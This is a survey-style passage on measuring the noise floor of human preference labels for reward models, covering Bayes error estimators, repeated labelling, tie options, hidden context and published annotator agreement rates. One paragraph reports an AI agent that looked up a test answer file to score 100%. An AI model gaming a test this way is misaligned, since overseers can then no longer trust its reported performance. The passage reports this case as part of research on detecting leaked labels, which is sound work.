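Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, built text datasets with a Bayes error they can calculate exactly. One simulates peer review. A program draws a paper's type and eight qualities, such as novelty and clarity, adds a small random adjustment, and applies a fixed rule to accept or reject the paper. Classifiers see a short memo that describes some of the qualities but never the adjustment. To find η for a memo, Dai and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the hidden situations that would produce it and calculate the share that leads to acceptance. Another dataset simulates companies that may default on their debts in the same way.

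They can raise the floor either by hiding qualities or by making the random adjustment larger. Their exact calculations show how much each contributes:

| Bayes error | All eight factors shown | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 0.034 | 0.091 | 0.109 |
| Peer review without the adjustment | 0 | 0.075 | 0.092 |
| Credit risk | 0.026 | 0.108 | 0.167 |
| Credit risk without the adjustment | 0 | 0.099 | 0.158 |

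When a company's cash buffer is hidden, the floor for credit risk is 0.108, and 0.099 of that would remain even if the outcomes involved no random adjustment. Hiding a factor affects a predictor the same way a lossy embedding does, and the total floor doesn't show how much of it would disappear with better information.

Dai and colleagues ran the one-neighbour and five-neighbour estimators on up to 4,000 cases. This was a favourable test, because the estimators worked from tables of the visible factors, with no text embedding to lose information. But the estimated ranges often lay entirely above the true floor, especially with all eight factors shown, where the floor was only 0.034 for peer review and 0.026 for credit risk. The estimates improved slowly with larger samples. Removing irrelevant fields, such as a paper's page count, lowered the estimates in that setting, but they still didn't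 match the true floor.

The likely cause is a shortage of close neighbours. A peer-review case can have any of 19,683 combinations of type and qualities, and the estimators searched only half of the 4,000 cases for a match. The one-neighbour lower bound exceeds the true floor of 0.034 when nearest-neighbour prediction is wrong on more than about 6.6% of cases. If the neighbours were no better than randomly chosen cases, the bound would be 0.241, the share of papers accepted.

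Preference pairs with open-ended prompts vary far more than these memos, so their nearest neighbours are probably worse matches. A developer who relied on the estimate might think the floor is higher than it is and stop improving a reward model too early. Averaging a few votes per pair causes the opposite error, making the floor look too low.

An overestimated floor would also cause false alarms about leaked test labels, but the alarm can work well when the floor is exact. Dai and colleagues had an AI agent write prediction programs, sometimes with access to the test answers. One program for predicting credit risk looked up the answers and scored 100%, above the 97.5% ceiling for those cases. Its expected accuracy under the exact probabilities was 96.1%, and its score fell to 83.8% when the researchers deleted the answer file.

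### Can a model's own uncertainty replace repeated labels?

The probability a reward model gives for each pair may be a poor estimate of η, judging by a similar test on images. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) fine-tuned eight vision models and compared their uncertainty with annotator disagreement on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of face images each labelled for emotion by up to ten people. The rank correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement was between 0.24 and 0.55, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Disagreement among the eight models tracked human disagreement only modestly better.

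For 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images, all eight models agreed on a label but the annotators did not. The CIFAR-10H figure overstates the problem because about 50 people labelled each image. If each person made a mistake 1% of the time, about 40% of perfectly clear images would lack a unanimous label. The correlations are more informative because they reflect how much the annotators disagreed.

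The models also learned from one label per image, which for FER+ was the majority vote. When the majority label is always the same, training on it doesn't teach a model to predict a 60–40 split. Reward models trained on individual choices may do better, because the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest on average when they predict the actual split. But even a well-calibrated prediction of 50% doesn't show whether evaluators are divided or the model lacks information.

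### What a second label adds

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with X-rays. A model gives a 50% probability that a broken bone needs a cast. Every such scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a need for a cast and half clearly show no need. With one doctor's label per scan, both possibilities produce equal numbers of each label. With two independent labels per scan, doctors disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

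Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use this to train a model that also estimates its own error. The model predicts two labels for the same item, and may "cheat" by using one to predict the other. If its probabilities were already right, the extra label wouldn't help. For a well-calibrated model, the average squared gap between its prediction p and the true soft label η is:

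V = p × (probability of the same label again − p)

Suppose a reward model predicts 50% for a group of pairs. If evaluators are evenly divided on every pair, seeing one vote leaves the prediction for the next at 50%, and V is 0. If η is 0.9 for half the pairs and 0.1 for the other half, a vote for the first output raises the probability of another from 50% to 82%. V is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, so the typical gap is √0.16 = 0.4. The reward model is wrong half the time on these pairs, while the Bayes error is 10%.

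Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which has many labels per image, so they could measure the gap directly. Their better pair-trained model estimated an average squared gap of 0.054, close to the actual 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks, whose disagreement is a common measure of model uncertainty, estimated 0.014 against an actual 0.053. On a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels, the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 although its actual gap rose to 0.148. The pair-trained model estimated 0.153 against an actual 0.150.

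The second label has to be a new judgement. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a pair-predicting model trained with only one real label per input can estimate the total uncertainty but can't separate its parts. Single labels still allow a weaker check, described in *Can we trust our models?* (2026). If a model predicts a distribution over possible values of η, its average should match the observed frequency among the items given that distribution. A model could pass this check even if the spread of its distribution is wrong.

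Ahdritz and colleagues' standard, higher-order calibration, goes beyond the average squared gap and requires the predicted distribution of η to match the true one among all items that receive the same prediction. Two labels per item are enough to estimate the average of η(1 − η) this way, but not to determine the Bayes error, because the same disagreement rate is compatible with a range of floors, as the earlier example of 73% agreement showed. More labels give a more detailed estimate, with an error that shrinks like 1/√k for k labels. Dai and colleagues confirmed in simulations that when k is small, a model can closely match the distribution of votes and still be far from the distribution of η.

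A developer can bound the overall floor by collecting a second independent label on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, without relabelling everything or training a special model. This sample gives the disagreement rate to within about three percentage points, and the bounds calculated from it don't depend on an embedding or close neighbours. For most preference datasets, this looks like a better use of money than a more elaborate single-label estimator.

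### When some mistakes cost more

The Bayes error counts every wrong prediction equally, which can mislead when one class is rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful and nothing distinguishes them, a classifier that calls everything harmless has an error rate of only 1%. Its balanced error, the average of the error rates on harmful and harmless outputs, is 50%. Ushio and colleagues derived the lowest achievable balanced error from soft labels, with θ as the overall share of the rare class:

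lowest balanced error = average of ½ × min(η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ))

They did the same for AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a harmless one. Rare classes need far more data. With 10,000 exact soft labels, their 95% guarantee for the best AUC has a margin of about 0.04 when the classes are equally common and 0.19 when one makes up 1%. When developers randomise the order of the two outputs in a preference pair, θ is 0.5 and the balanced error equals the ordinary error, so these measures matter more for labels such as "harmful".

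Unequal losses matter for preference pairs too. Suppose a reward model compares medical advice with a refusal, and ranking dangerous advice first is nine times as bad as rejecting good advice. Let η be the probability that a well-informed evaluator prefers the advice. The expected loss is 9(1 − η) if the model ranks the advice first and η if it ranks the refusal first, so it should rank the advice first only if η is above 0.9, rather than 0.5. The lowest achievable loss is the average of min(9(1 − η), η) across pairs.

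Two datasets with the same Bayes error can have different cost floors. If η is 0.9 on every pair, the Bayes error is 10% and the cost floor is 0.9. If η is 1 on half the pairs and 0.8 on the other half, the Bayes error is still 10%, but the cost floor is 0.4.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) extends the soft-label estimator to costs of this kind. They mainly study fairness rules, such as approving equal shares of two groups, which shift each group's threshold by an amount that depends on the data. They therefore use one part of the sample to estimate the thresholds and another to estimate the error. When the costs are fixed in advance, as in the medical example, the threshold is already known.

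To set the penalty for each kind of error, we have to decide what a minority vote means. If 20% of evaluators prefer the refusal, overruling them is a serious mistake if they noticed a dangerous dose, but not if they disliked the tone of the advice or clicked the wrong button.

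## The view that disagreement mixes causes a forced choice hides

Suppose a hundred people compare two replies to a user who has just lost a job. One reply consoles, the other gives practical advice, and each gets fifty votes. All hundred people may be wavering and could easily answer differently tomorrow. Or half may firmly prefer consolation and the other half advice. Or perhaps nobody prefers either reply, because the two seem equally good or too different to compare, and people chose one only because the form required it.

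The noise floor is 50% in every case, but a developer should respond differently to each. If people waver, more votes will reveal any slight overall preference. If there are two camps, more votes won't help, and the model would do better to find out which kind of reply the user wants. If people have no preference, the developer should let them say so. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no number of ordinary preference labels can distinguish these cases. The distinction matters in practice, since *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the disagreements it examined to unclear prompts and differences in taste rather than to mistakes.

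### Three quantities behind a split vote

Saravanan and colleagues use a model in which an evaluator privately prefers the first output, prefers the second, or has no strict preference. We score these responses +1, −1 and 0, and call an evaluator's average score their lean. Someone who prefers the first output 80% of the time and the second 20% has a lean of 0.6.

Average preference, μ, is the mean lean across evaluators. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the lean across evaluators. It is 0 if they all have the same lean and can't exceed 1. The non-binary share, α, is how often evaluators have no strict preference, whether they see a tie, refuse to judge or find the outputs incomparable.

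Most datasets contain only forced choices, and the reward model gets no information about who made them. Saravanan and colleagues assume that evaluators with no preference pick either output with equal probability. The share who choose the first output is then:

η = (1 + μ) / 2

If 70% choose the first output, μ is 0.4. Since τ and α don't appear in the formula, even unlimited labels determine only μ. The other two can take any values within these limits:

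0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ|  and  0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limits hold because someone who has no preference with probability a can't have a lean further from zero than 1 − a. Averaging this over evaluators gives the limit on α. A lean is between −1 and 1, so its square is no larger than its size and is also at most 1 − a. The mean squared lean is therefore at most 1 − α, and the variance τ, which is that mean minus μ², is at most 1 − α − μ².

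Every combination of τ and α within the limits describes a possible population. When 70% choose the first output, every evaluator may have a 70% chance of choosing it (τ = 0, α = 0). Or 70% may always prefer the first output and 30% always prefer the second (τ = 0.84, α = 0). Or 40% may always prefer the first while the other 60% have no preference and split evenly (τ = 0.24, α = 0.6).

For an even vote, the extreme cases look like this:

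| | Everyone wavers | Two firm camps | Nobody has a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ, τ, α | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Choose the first output | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One person, asked twice, gives different answers | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Choose "no preference" when they can | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Any test that uses only anonymous forced choices to distinguish two of these populations will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Asking people twice identifies the firm camps but doesn't separate wavering from having no preference. A "no preference" option identifies the people who have none, but on its own it doesn't separate wavering from firm camps, so developers need both.

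### Asking the same person twice

Let p be the probability that a particular evaluator picks the first output. This evaluator gives different answers on two occasions with probability 2p(1 − p), while two randomly chosen evaluators disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), where η is the average of p. The gap between the average self-disagreement and the disagreement across people is twice the variance of p. The lean is 2p − 1, so its variance is four times the variance of p. Hence:

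τ = 2 × (disagreement across people − self-disagreement)

If two people disagree 30% of the time and one person disagrees with themselves 12% of the time, τ is 2 × 0.18 = 0.36. Of the 30 percentage points of disagreement between two people, 12 match how often people disagree with themselves, and stable differences between people account for the other 18.

This also shows how much a predictor could gain from knowing who is voting. For a single pair with 30% disagreement, the more popular output gets about 82% of the votes, so a predictor that doesn't know who is voting has an error rate of at least about 18%. For a predictor that knows which output each evaluator tends to prefer, the minimum is between 6.4% and 12%, which follows from applying the earlier inequality between disagreement and Bayes error to self-disagreement.

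Repeats still leave α open. In this example, anywhere from none to 24% of responses could come from people with no preference.

### Offering a way out

With a "no preference" option, α is the share of people who choose it. Estimating α also takes far fewer labels than estimating τ. Under the bound that Saravanan and colleagues use, 185 labels on a pair are enough to estimate α to within 0.1 at 95% confidence.

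Some projects already collect such answers. MultiPref, one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues studied, let annotators mark ties, while HelpSteer3's six-step scale did not. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) extend the Bradley–Terry model so that training can use tie labels instead of discarding them.

A single "no preference" button still groups people who see two equally good replies with people who can't compare them. Saravanan and colleagues show that telling these groups apart requires separate buttons. The distinction can matter because a policy may safely produce either of two equally good replies, but may need to ask the user a question when the replies are incomparable.

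A developer could also ask the same people twice, offering the option both times. This design identifies μ, τ and α together, and shows whether the same people lack a preference each time.

### What the theorem assumes about people

The formula for τ requires a person's two answers to be independent, given that person's lean, but they aren't independent if people remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose everyone is equally likely to choose either option in a pair, but half of the people repeat their first answer from memory. Self-disagreement falls from 50% to 25%, and the formula gives a τ of 0.5 when the true value is 0.

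*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sensibly waited three days before repeating comparisons and hid the earlier choices. Its ten participants preferred the same response again in 68% of 75 comparisons. A longer gap weakens memory further but also gives people more time to change their minds, which the formula counts as wavering.

Developers may also mistake an annotator's inconsistency for carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing annotators the same sample twice to monitor their effort, on the assumption that committed annotators are highly consistent. But when two outputs are nearly equal, honest annotators will often choose differently the second time.

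The assumption that evaluators break ties like a fair coin is more fragile. Suppose 70% of evaluators have no preference and click on whichever output comes first, while the other 30% prefer the second. The first output wins, even though everyone with a preference prefers the second. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if the tie-breaking bias is unknown, forced choices don't even determine μ. Randomizing the order for each evaluator cancels a habit of clicking on the first output, but not a habit of picking the longer one when in doubt.

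Consistent tie-breaking can also make people with no preference seem to have firm, opposing preferences. If half of them always choose the longer output when they see a tie and half always choose the shorter, they will repeat their answers perfectly, and τ will appear to be 1.

Even a correct τ doesn't show why people differ. If two annotation teams had different instructions, persistent disagreement would be high, and the remedy would be to fix the instructions. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge this, but the decision rule they test is to personalise whenever τ is high and α is low, so a developer would have to check the cause before applying it.

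Their experiments confirm the algebra but don't test whether real evaluators behave as the model assumes, because all the data came from the model itself. With only forced choices, their rule did little better than chance at deciding whether to average the votes, personalise or ask for more information. With both repeats and an abstain option, it recovered all three decisions reliably.

### How many repeats?

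For a single pair, the guarantees require an impractical amount of data. When τ and α are each at least 0.1 from the decision thresholds, the sufficient condition for choosing the right action with 95% confidence is about 15,300 people who each answer twice, plus about 61,000 single labels and 960 labels with an abstain option. Estimating τ to within 0.1 takes about 3,500 people answering twice and 14,000 single labels.

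These numbers cover the worst case. In the example with 30% and 12% disagreement, a normal approximation suggests that about 330 people answering twice and 740 single labels would be enough for a margin of 0.1. That is still far more than the three to five evaluators per pair in a typical dataset with repeated labels.

Developers can instead average over many pairs, since the average τ is twice the average gap. With 1,000 pairs, each labelled twice by one person and once by another, the margin in the same example is about 0.06. But they can't then tell which pairs are divided. An average τ of 0.36 could mean that people differ moderately on every pair, or that they split into completely opposed camps on 36% of pairs and have no stable differences on the rest.

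Developers also have to compare the votes pair by pair before averaging. Suppose evaluators all agree on every pair and always repeat their own answers, and the better output comes first half the time. If a developer lumped all the votes together, μ would appear to be 0 and the formula would give a τ of 1, although nobody disagrees. Estimating μ separately for each pair and squaring it makes τ too low when there are few labels. If evaluators are evenly split on a pair, an estimate from three labels is too low by 1/3 on average. Counting disagreements directly avoids both problems.

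Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, offer a way to do without literal repeats. They train a model on two labels from the same person, usually for different pairs of outputs, to predict how likely that person is to make both choices. They then apply it to one pair entered twice, as if the person had answered the same question again. If the predicted probability of choosing the first output both times is J, then:

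τ = 4 × (J − η²)

For an even vote, J is 0.5 and τ is 1 if there are two firm camps, but J is 0.25 and τ is 0 if everyone wavers. The dataset only has to record which labels came from the same person, and memory can't interfere because nobody answers the same question twice. But the prediction for a repeated question is extrapolated from different questions and could be badly wrong for an unusual pair.

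*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes a looser comparison, between one annotator's ratings of similar prompts. It treats large inconsistencies as evidence that some labels don't reflect stable preferences, though a small change in a prompt can also justify a different rating.

### Choosing among three outputs

Comparing many different pairs can completely fail to reveal the camps when each person makes only one choice between two outputs, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that an output's value to a person is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and formality, and that the weights vary between people. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite set, the vote is 50–50 on every possible pair, just as it would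 be if nobody cared about any of the features.

Asking people to choose the best of three outputs can distinguish opposing preferences from indifference. Half of a group of evaluators might value a short, a medium and a long summary at −3, 0 and 3, while the other half value them at 3, 0 and −3. Under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses each output with a probability proportional to e raised to its value. Only about 5% of this group would then choose the medium summary, whereas a third would choose it if everyone valued all three equally. In both cases, every two-way comparison would be an even split.

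Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from 2012 econometrics work by Fox and co-authors. If unlimited people each make one choice among three outputs, their choices identify the whole distribution of weights, provided the outputs' features vary enough and don't depend on who is choosing. Having each person make many varied two-way choices also works, but the number of choices per person must grow with the number of weights, which would be enormous for a realistic reward model.

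They tested the idea with simulated users who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Moving from two options to three raised accuracy for the two opposed groups, from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third group. Models trained on plentiful data with the correct group labels reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposed groups. Three-way choices therefore helped where the theory predicts, but achieved only a minority of the possible gain.

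One choice among three doesn't show whether differences in taste are stable, either. People who each want a long summary on some days and a short one on others would produce the same choices as two groups with fixed preferences. The calculation shows how widely tastes vary across choices, but only repeated or linked labels can show whether they vary between people or within each person.

### What anonymous votes do to the scores

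*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a developer ignores these differences and trains one reward model. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as an evaluator's identity, mood or instructions.

They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users vote against mentioning the grant, the reward model will score answers higher when they leave it out.

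Whether that is right depends on how much each group cares. Suppose each high-income student loses 1 unit of value in time wasted reading the information. If it is worth 10 units to each low-income student, mentioning the grant adds 1.2 units per student on average. If it is worth only 2, mentioning the grant loses 0.4 units per student on average, even though the votes are the same in both cases.

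Repeats and an abstain option wouldn't settle this. If everyone has a firm preference, both cases have the same μ, τ and α, because these quantities describe how often people choose an output rather than how much they gain from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can use comparisons with hidden context to rank outputs by average value, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to a broad class of models in which people choose with some randomness.

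What the reward model learns instead is the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each output by its average chance of beating the others. When hidden context affects every output in the same random way, this gives the same order as average value. It can go wrong when some people care much more than others, as Shirali and colleagues show with three equally large groups reading summaries:

| Value to each group | Short | Medium | Long |
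|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

With Bradley–Terry choices, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it ranks first even though it has the lowest average value. The Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues estimated values from public opinion surveys and found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions.

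Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a test for signs of hidden context. Their reward model predicts a range of values for each output, and r² measures how much of the total variation comes from differences between outputs. They tried it on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some evaluators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In one version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when they combined the two sets without recording which labels came from which.

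The test detected the missing instructions, but a low r² doesn't identify the cause. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random lapses of judgement as hidden context, so inconsistent evaluators could lower r² too.

Their reward models were still useful even though they didn't identify the causes of disagreement. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Using a score near the bottom of the range their models predicted for each answer cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

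### The reply from the noise view

Someone who treats disagreement as noise can accept these theorems and still keep the noise floor. If people split evenly on a pair, no predictor can expect to beat 50% accuracy on the next anonymous label, whether people waver, belong to opposing camps or have no preference. A developer doesn't need to know the cause of the split to judge whether a reward model could predict such labels better.

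Ignoring the cause of disagreement may also do little harm. Shirali and colleagues simulated three groups of users who liked long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as average value, while a model trained only on pairs where all three groups agreed ranked 93.9% correctly. This improvement was modest and required labels from every group on every pair.

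This reply works for predicting labels, but the floor doesn't show how to spend the next part of an annotation budget. A reward model that already predicts anonymous labels as well as possible might still gain a lot from knowing who the user is, or nothing. A few hundred repeated comparisons with a "no preference" option would help a developer decide, at a small fraction of the cost of a large preference dataset.

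They would reveal very little in the backup example, where about 999 evaluators in 1,000 choose the clean log. Here μ is about 0.998, so under the fair-coin assumption α can't exceed 0.002 and τ can't exceed 0.004. The target is still ambiguous even though the evaluators almost all agree.

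## What repeated annotation of the same items has found

Two people comparing the same pair of AI outputs usually agree between 60% and 80% of the time, and this rate has shown no clear trend since 2020. Some projects now release every annotator's vote instead of a single merged label, so researchers can see which pairs people disagree on and look for the reasons.

### Agreement rates since 2019

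In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first attempts to train language models on human choices, researchers and hired labellers chose the best of several texts. They agreed 44% of the time when judging sentiment and 38% when judging summaries. These rates look very low partly because chance produces much less agreement when there are several options than when there are two.

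In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post and agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time, so inexperience can't explain much of the disagreement. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Perhaps one researcher had often noticed something the other had missed, but people may also defer to each other in a discussion.

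For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the evaluators who produced the training data. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not obviously raise agreement. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only about 63% agreement, but this is between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, whom Anthropic had not filtered by label quality.

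Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the disagreement about overall quality probably came from how people weighed the two. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness judgements and 86% of harmlessness judgements.

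Some recent papers report higher agreement. Annotators for *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, agreed on nearly 80% of 300 random samples. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% for answers to legal questions, but it checked only 5% of 1,331 pairs, or about 67, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points.

The earlier inequality between disagreement and Bayes error gives a range for the accuracy ceiling on each dataset, if we treat the votes as independent two-way choices:

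| Source | What people judged | Two people agree | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries | 72% | 72–83% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied prompts | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Overall preference | 61.65% | 62–74% |
| *RMB* | Helpfulness | 70% | 70–82% |
| *RMB* | Harmlessness | 86% | 86–92% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Legal answers | about 80% | 80–89% |

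The InstructGPT reward models were 72.4% accurate, which almost exactly matches the rate at which their evaluators agreed with each other, but the limit on the models' accuracy could be as high as 84%.

### Ties and filters

An agreement rate also depends on how a project counts ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time and directly contradicted each other 10% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, one person called a tie and the other didn't. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples and two of the three on another 52.54%, which the paper calls a high level of consistency. On average, then, two annotators gave the same label about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers.

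Filtering changes the figures even more. Projects with graded answers often report weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each annotation. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), applying the same filter as for HelpSteer3 raised kappa to 0.843, and then removing ties raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for the filtered HelpSteer3 pairs.

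These high values describe the cleaned dataset rather than how much people agree. Filtering also doesn't necessarily improve the reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that attempts to filter labels generally made its reward model less accurate.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues used the unfiltered annotations from two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of outputs, each judged by four annotators, who could choose a tie or say that one output was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each output for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

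In one study, a pair counted as "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which output was better and at least one had a significant preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far below the values for filtered data.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then independently applied the list to 50 new pairs from each. Many pairs had more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

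| What annotators differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Meaning of an unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
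| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in the outputs | 14% | 24% |

MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals matter there and hardly at all in HelpSteer2.

The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa was 0.59 and 0.58). Still, length, format and unclear prompts come up so often that the main conclusion, that most of this disagreement isn't carelessness, looks safe.

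The last row covers AI mistakes that annotators either missed or weighed differently. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a mathematical group. One answer offers Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the sieve of Eratosthenes, neither of which does the job on its own. Annotators disagreed about which wrong answer was better. Zhang and colleagues examined only pairs on which annotators diverged, which excludes any pair where every annotator missed the same mistake and preferred the same answer. The 14% and 24% therefore don't measure how often mistakes distort the labels.

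### Reward models on divided pairs

On an evenly divided pair, a reward model should give the two outputs nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the majority labels from each dataset and measured how strongly they favoured one output on about 500 test pairs. The table gives the average probability they assigned to their own preferred output:

| Annotators' votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
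|---|---|---|
| No one opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 75% |
| Most called it a tie | 66% | 67% |
| Diverging | 80% | 72% |
| Significant preferences both ways | 82% | 73% |

The reward models were about as confident on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where annotators agreed. They were less confident on ties, so they had learned something about when two outputs are equally good, but not about when people want different things. Training on every vote instead of the majority lowered the models' confidence overall, but on MultiPref it was still 67% for agreed pairs and 66% for divided ones.

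Random mistakes in the labels would do less damage. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. Most of the resulting reward models kept more than 90% of their original accuracy, and the worst kept 79%. If 70% of evaluators prefer an output, reversing 30% of labels at random leaves it with 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the votes. That is still a majority, so a model with enough data can still learn the right order. In the experiments, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the noise increased. But when people disagree for a reason, a model may learn one group's answer and apply it with confidence.

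Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict both an average score and a variance for each output. They measured how often a model ranked a pair of outputs that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than a pair they agreed on, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored 44% to 49%. The new model scored 61.5% on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2 without losing accuracy on preferences, but it is still far too unreliable to replace repeated votes.

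Language models used as judges also tend to pick a winner even when annotators disagree. One judge did so in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts they predicted to be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. On 21 of them, some models complied with the request and others refused, and the judge always preferred the model that complied. A developer who had deliberately chosen a cautious policy would therefore lose points for refusing those prompts.

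### The same person, asked again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether annotators have any preference to report. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that people often gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes.

Researchers searched two datasets for signs that individual annotators are inconsistent. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers used an embedding model to find cases in which one person had rated two very similar items. The two ratings were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 such cases in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three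 times, at 10, 50 and 100.

The PluriHarms figure overstates the inconsistency. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of those pairs differed in harmfulness, so a careful person should have rated them differently. On the three equivalent pairs, 29.2% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart. Even this figure may be unreliable, because the published breakdown is inconsistent. It implies that about 255 ratings of the non-equivalent pairs were 16 to 30 points apart, which is more than the 240 large gaps reported for all seven pairs.

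Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these, or 57%, as non-attitudes, which is less than 4% of the 683 cases they started with. Because they counted an inconsistency as a non-attitude if the exchange gave people little basis for a preference, as with the greeting, their finding that non-attitudes cluster in generic exchanges is close to circular.

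Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the final labels. When they removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency pushes the average towards leniency, rather than adding only harmless noise.

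A simpler possible explanation is that keeping only consistent annotators favours strict ones, whether or not their judgements are better. Someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, while someone who uses the whole scale easily can. Removing people at random would also reverse some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

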